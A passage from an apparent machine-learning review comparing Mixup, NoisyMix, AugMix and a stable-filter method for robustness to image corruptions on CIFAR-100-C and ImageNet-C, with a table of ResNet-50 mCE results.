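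The last row adds mixing with noise, as in NoisyMix but without the consistency loss, to TrivialAugment. This lowered corrupted error on CIFAR-100 by 3.3 points and clean error by 0.5. Mixing therefore helped a moderately strong recipe but hurt a very strong one. After 600 epochs, the best version of the stylised pipeline, which did not mix photographs of different classes, had an error of 25.1% on CIFAR-100-C, against 27.2% for NoisyMix, though it had the advantage of the extra synthetic images.

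### Mixup with more stable filters

Yang and colleagues' 2026 method changes the network instead of the images. During training, it identifies the internal filters whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of these stable filters. Yang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with and without Mixup, so their results also show whether Mixup still helps a network that has gained robustness in another way. The table gives the mCE of a ResNet-50.

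| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C, stable filters | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-C-bar, stable filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.4 |

Mixup lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C by 5.0 points in the ordinary network and by 4.3 in the one with stable filters, so the improvements from Mixup and stable filters are nearly additive. Better overall accuracy cannot account for the 4.3-point drop. The stable filters lowered clean accuracy in all the networks and shrank Mixup's lead over standard training from 1.0 point to 0.4, and a lead of 0.4 would reduce mCE by well under one point.

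With stable filters, Mixup and AugMix tied on the standard corruptions, but Mixup was 4.3 points better on the dissimilar ones. Mixup's robustness on ImageNet therefore holds when the network or the test changes, while AugMix's advantage again depends on which corruptions the test contains.
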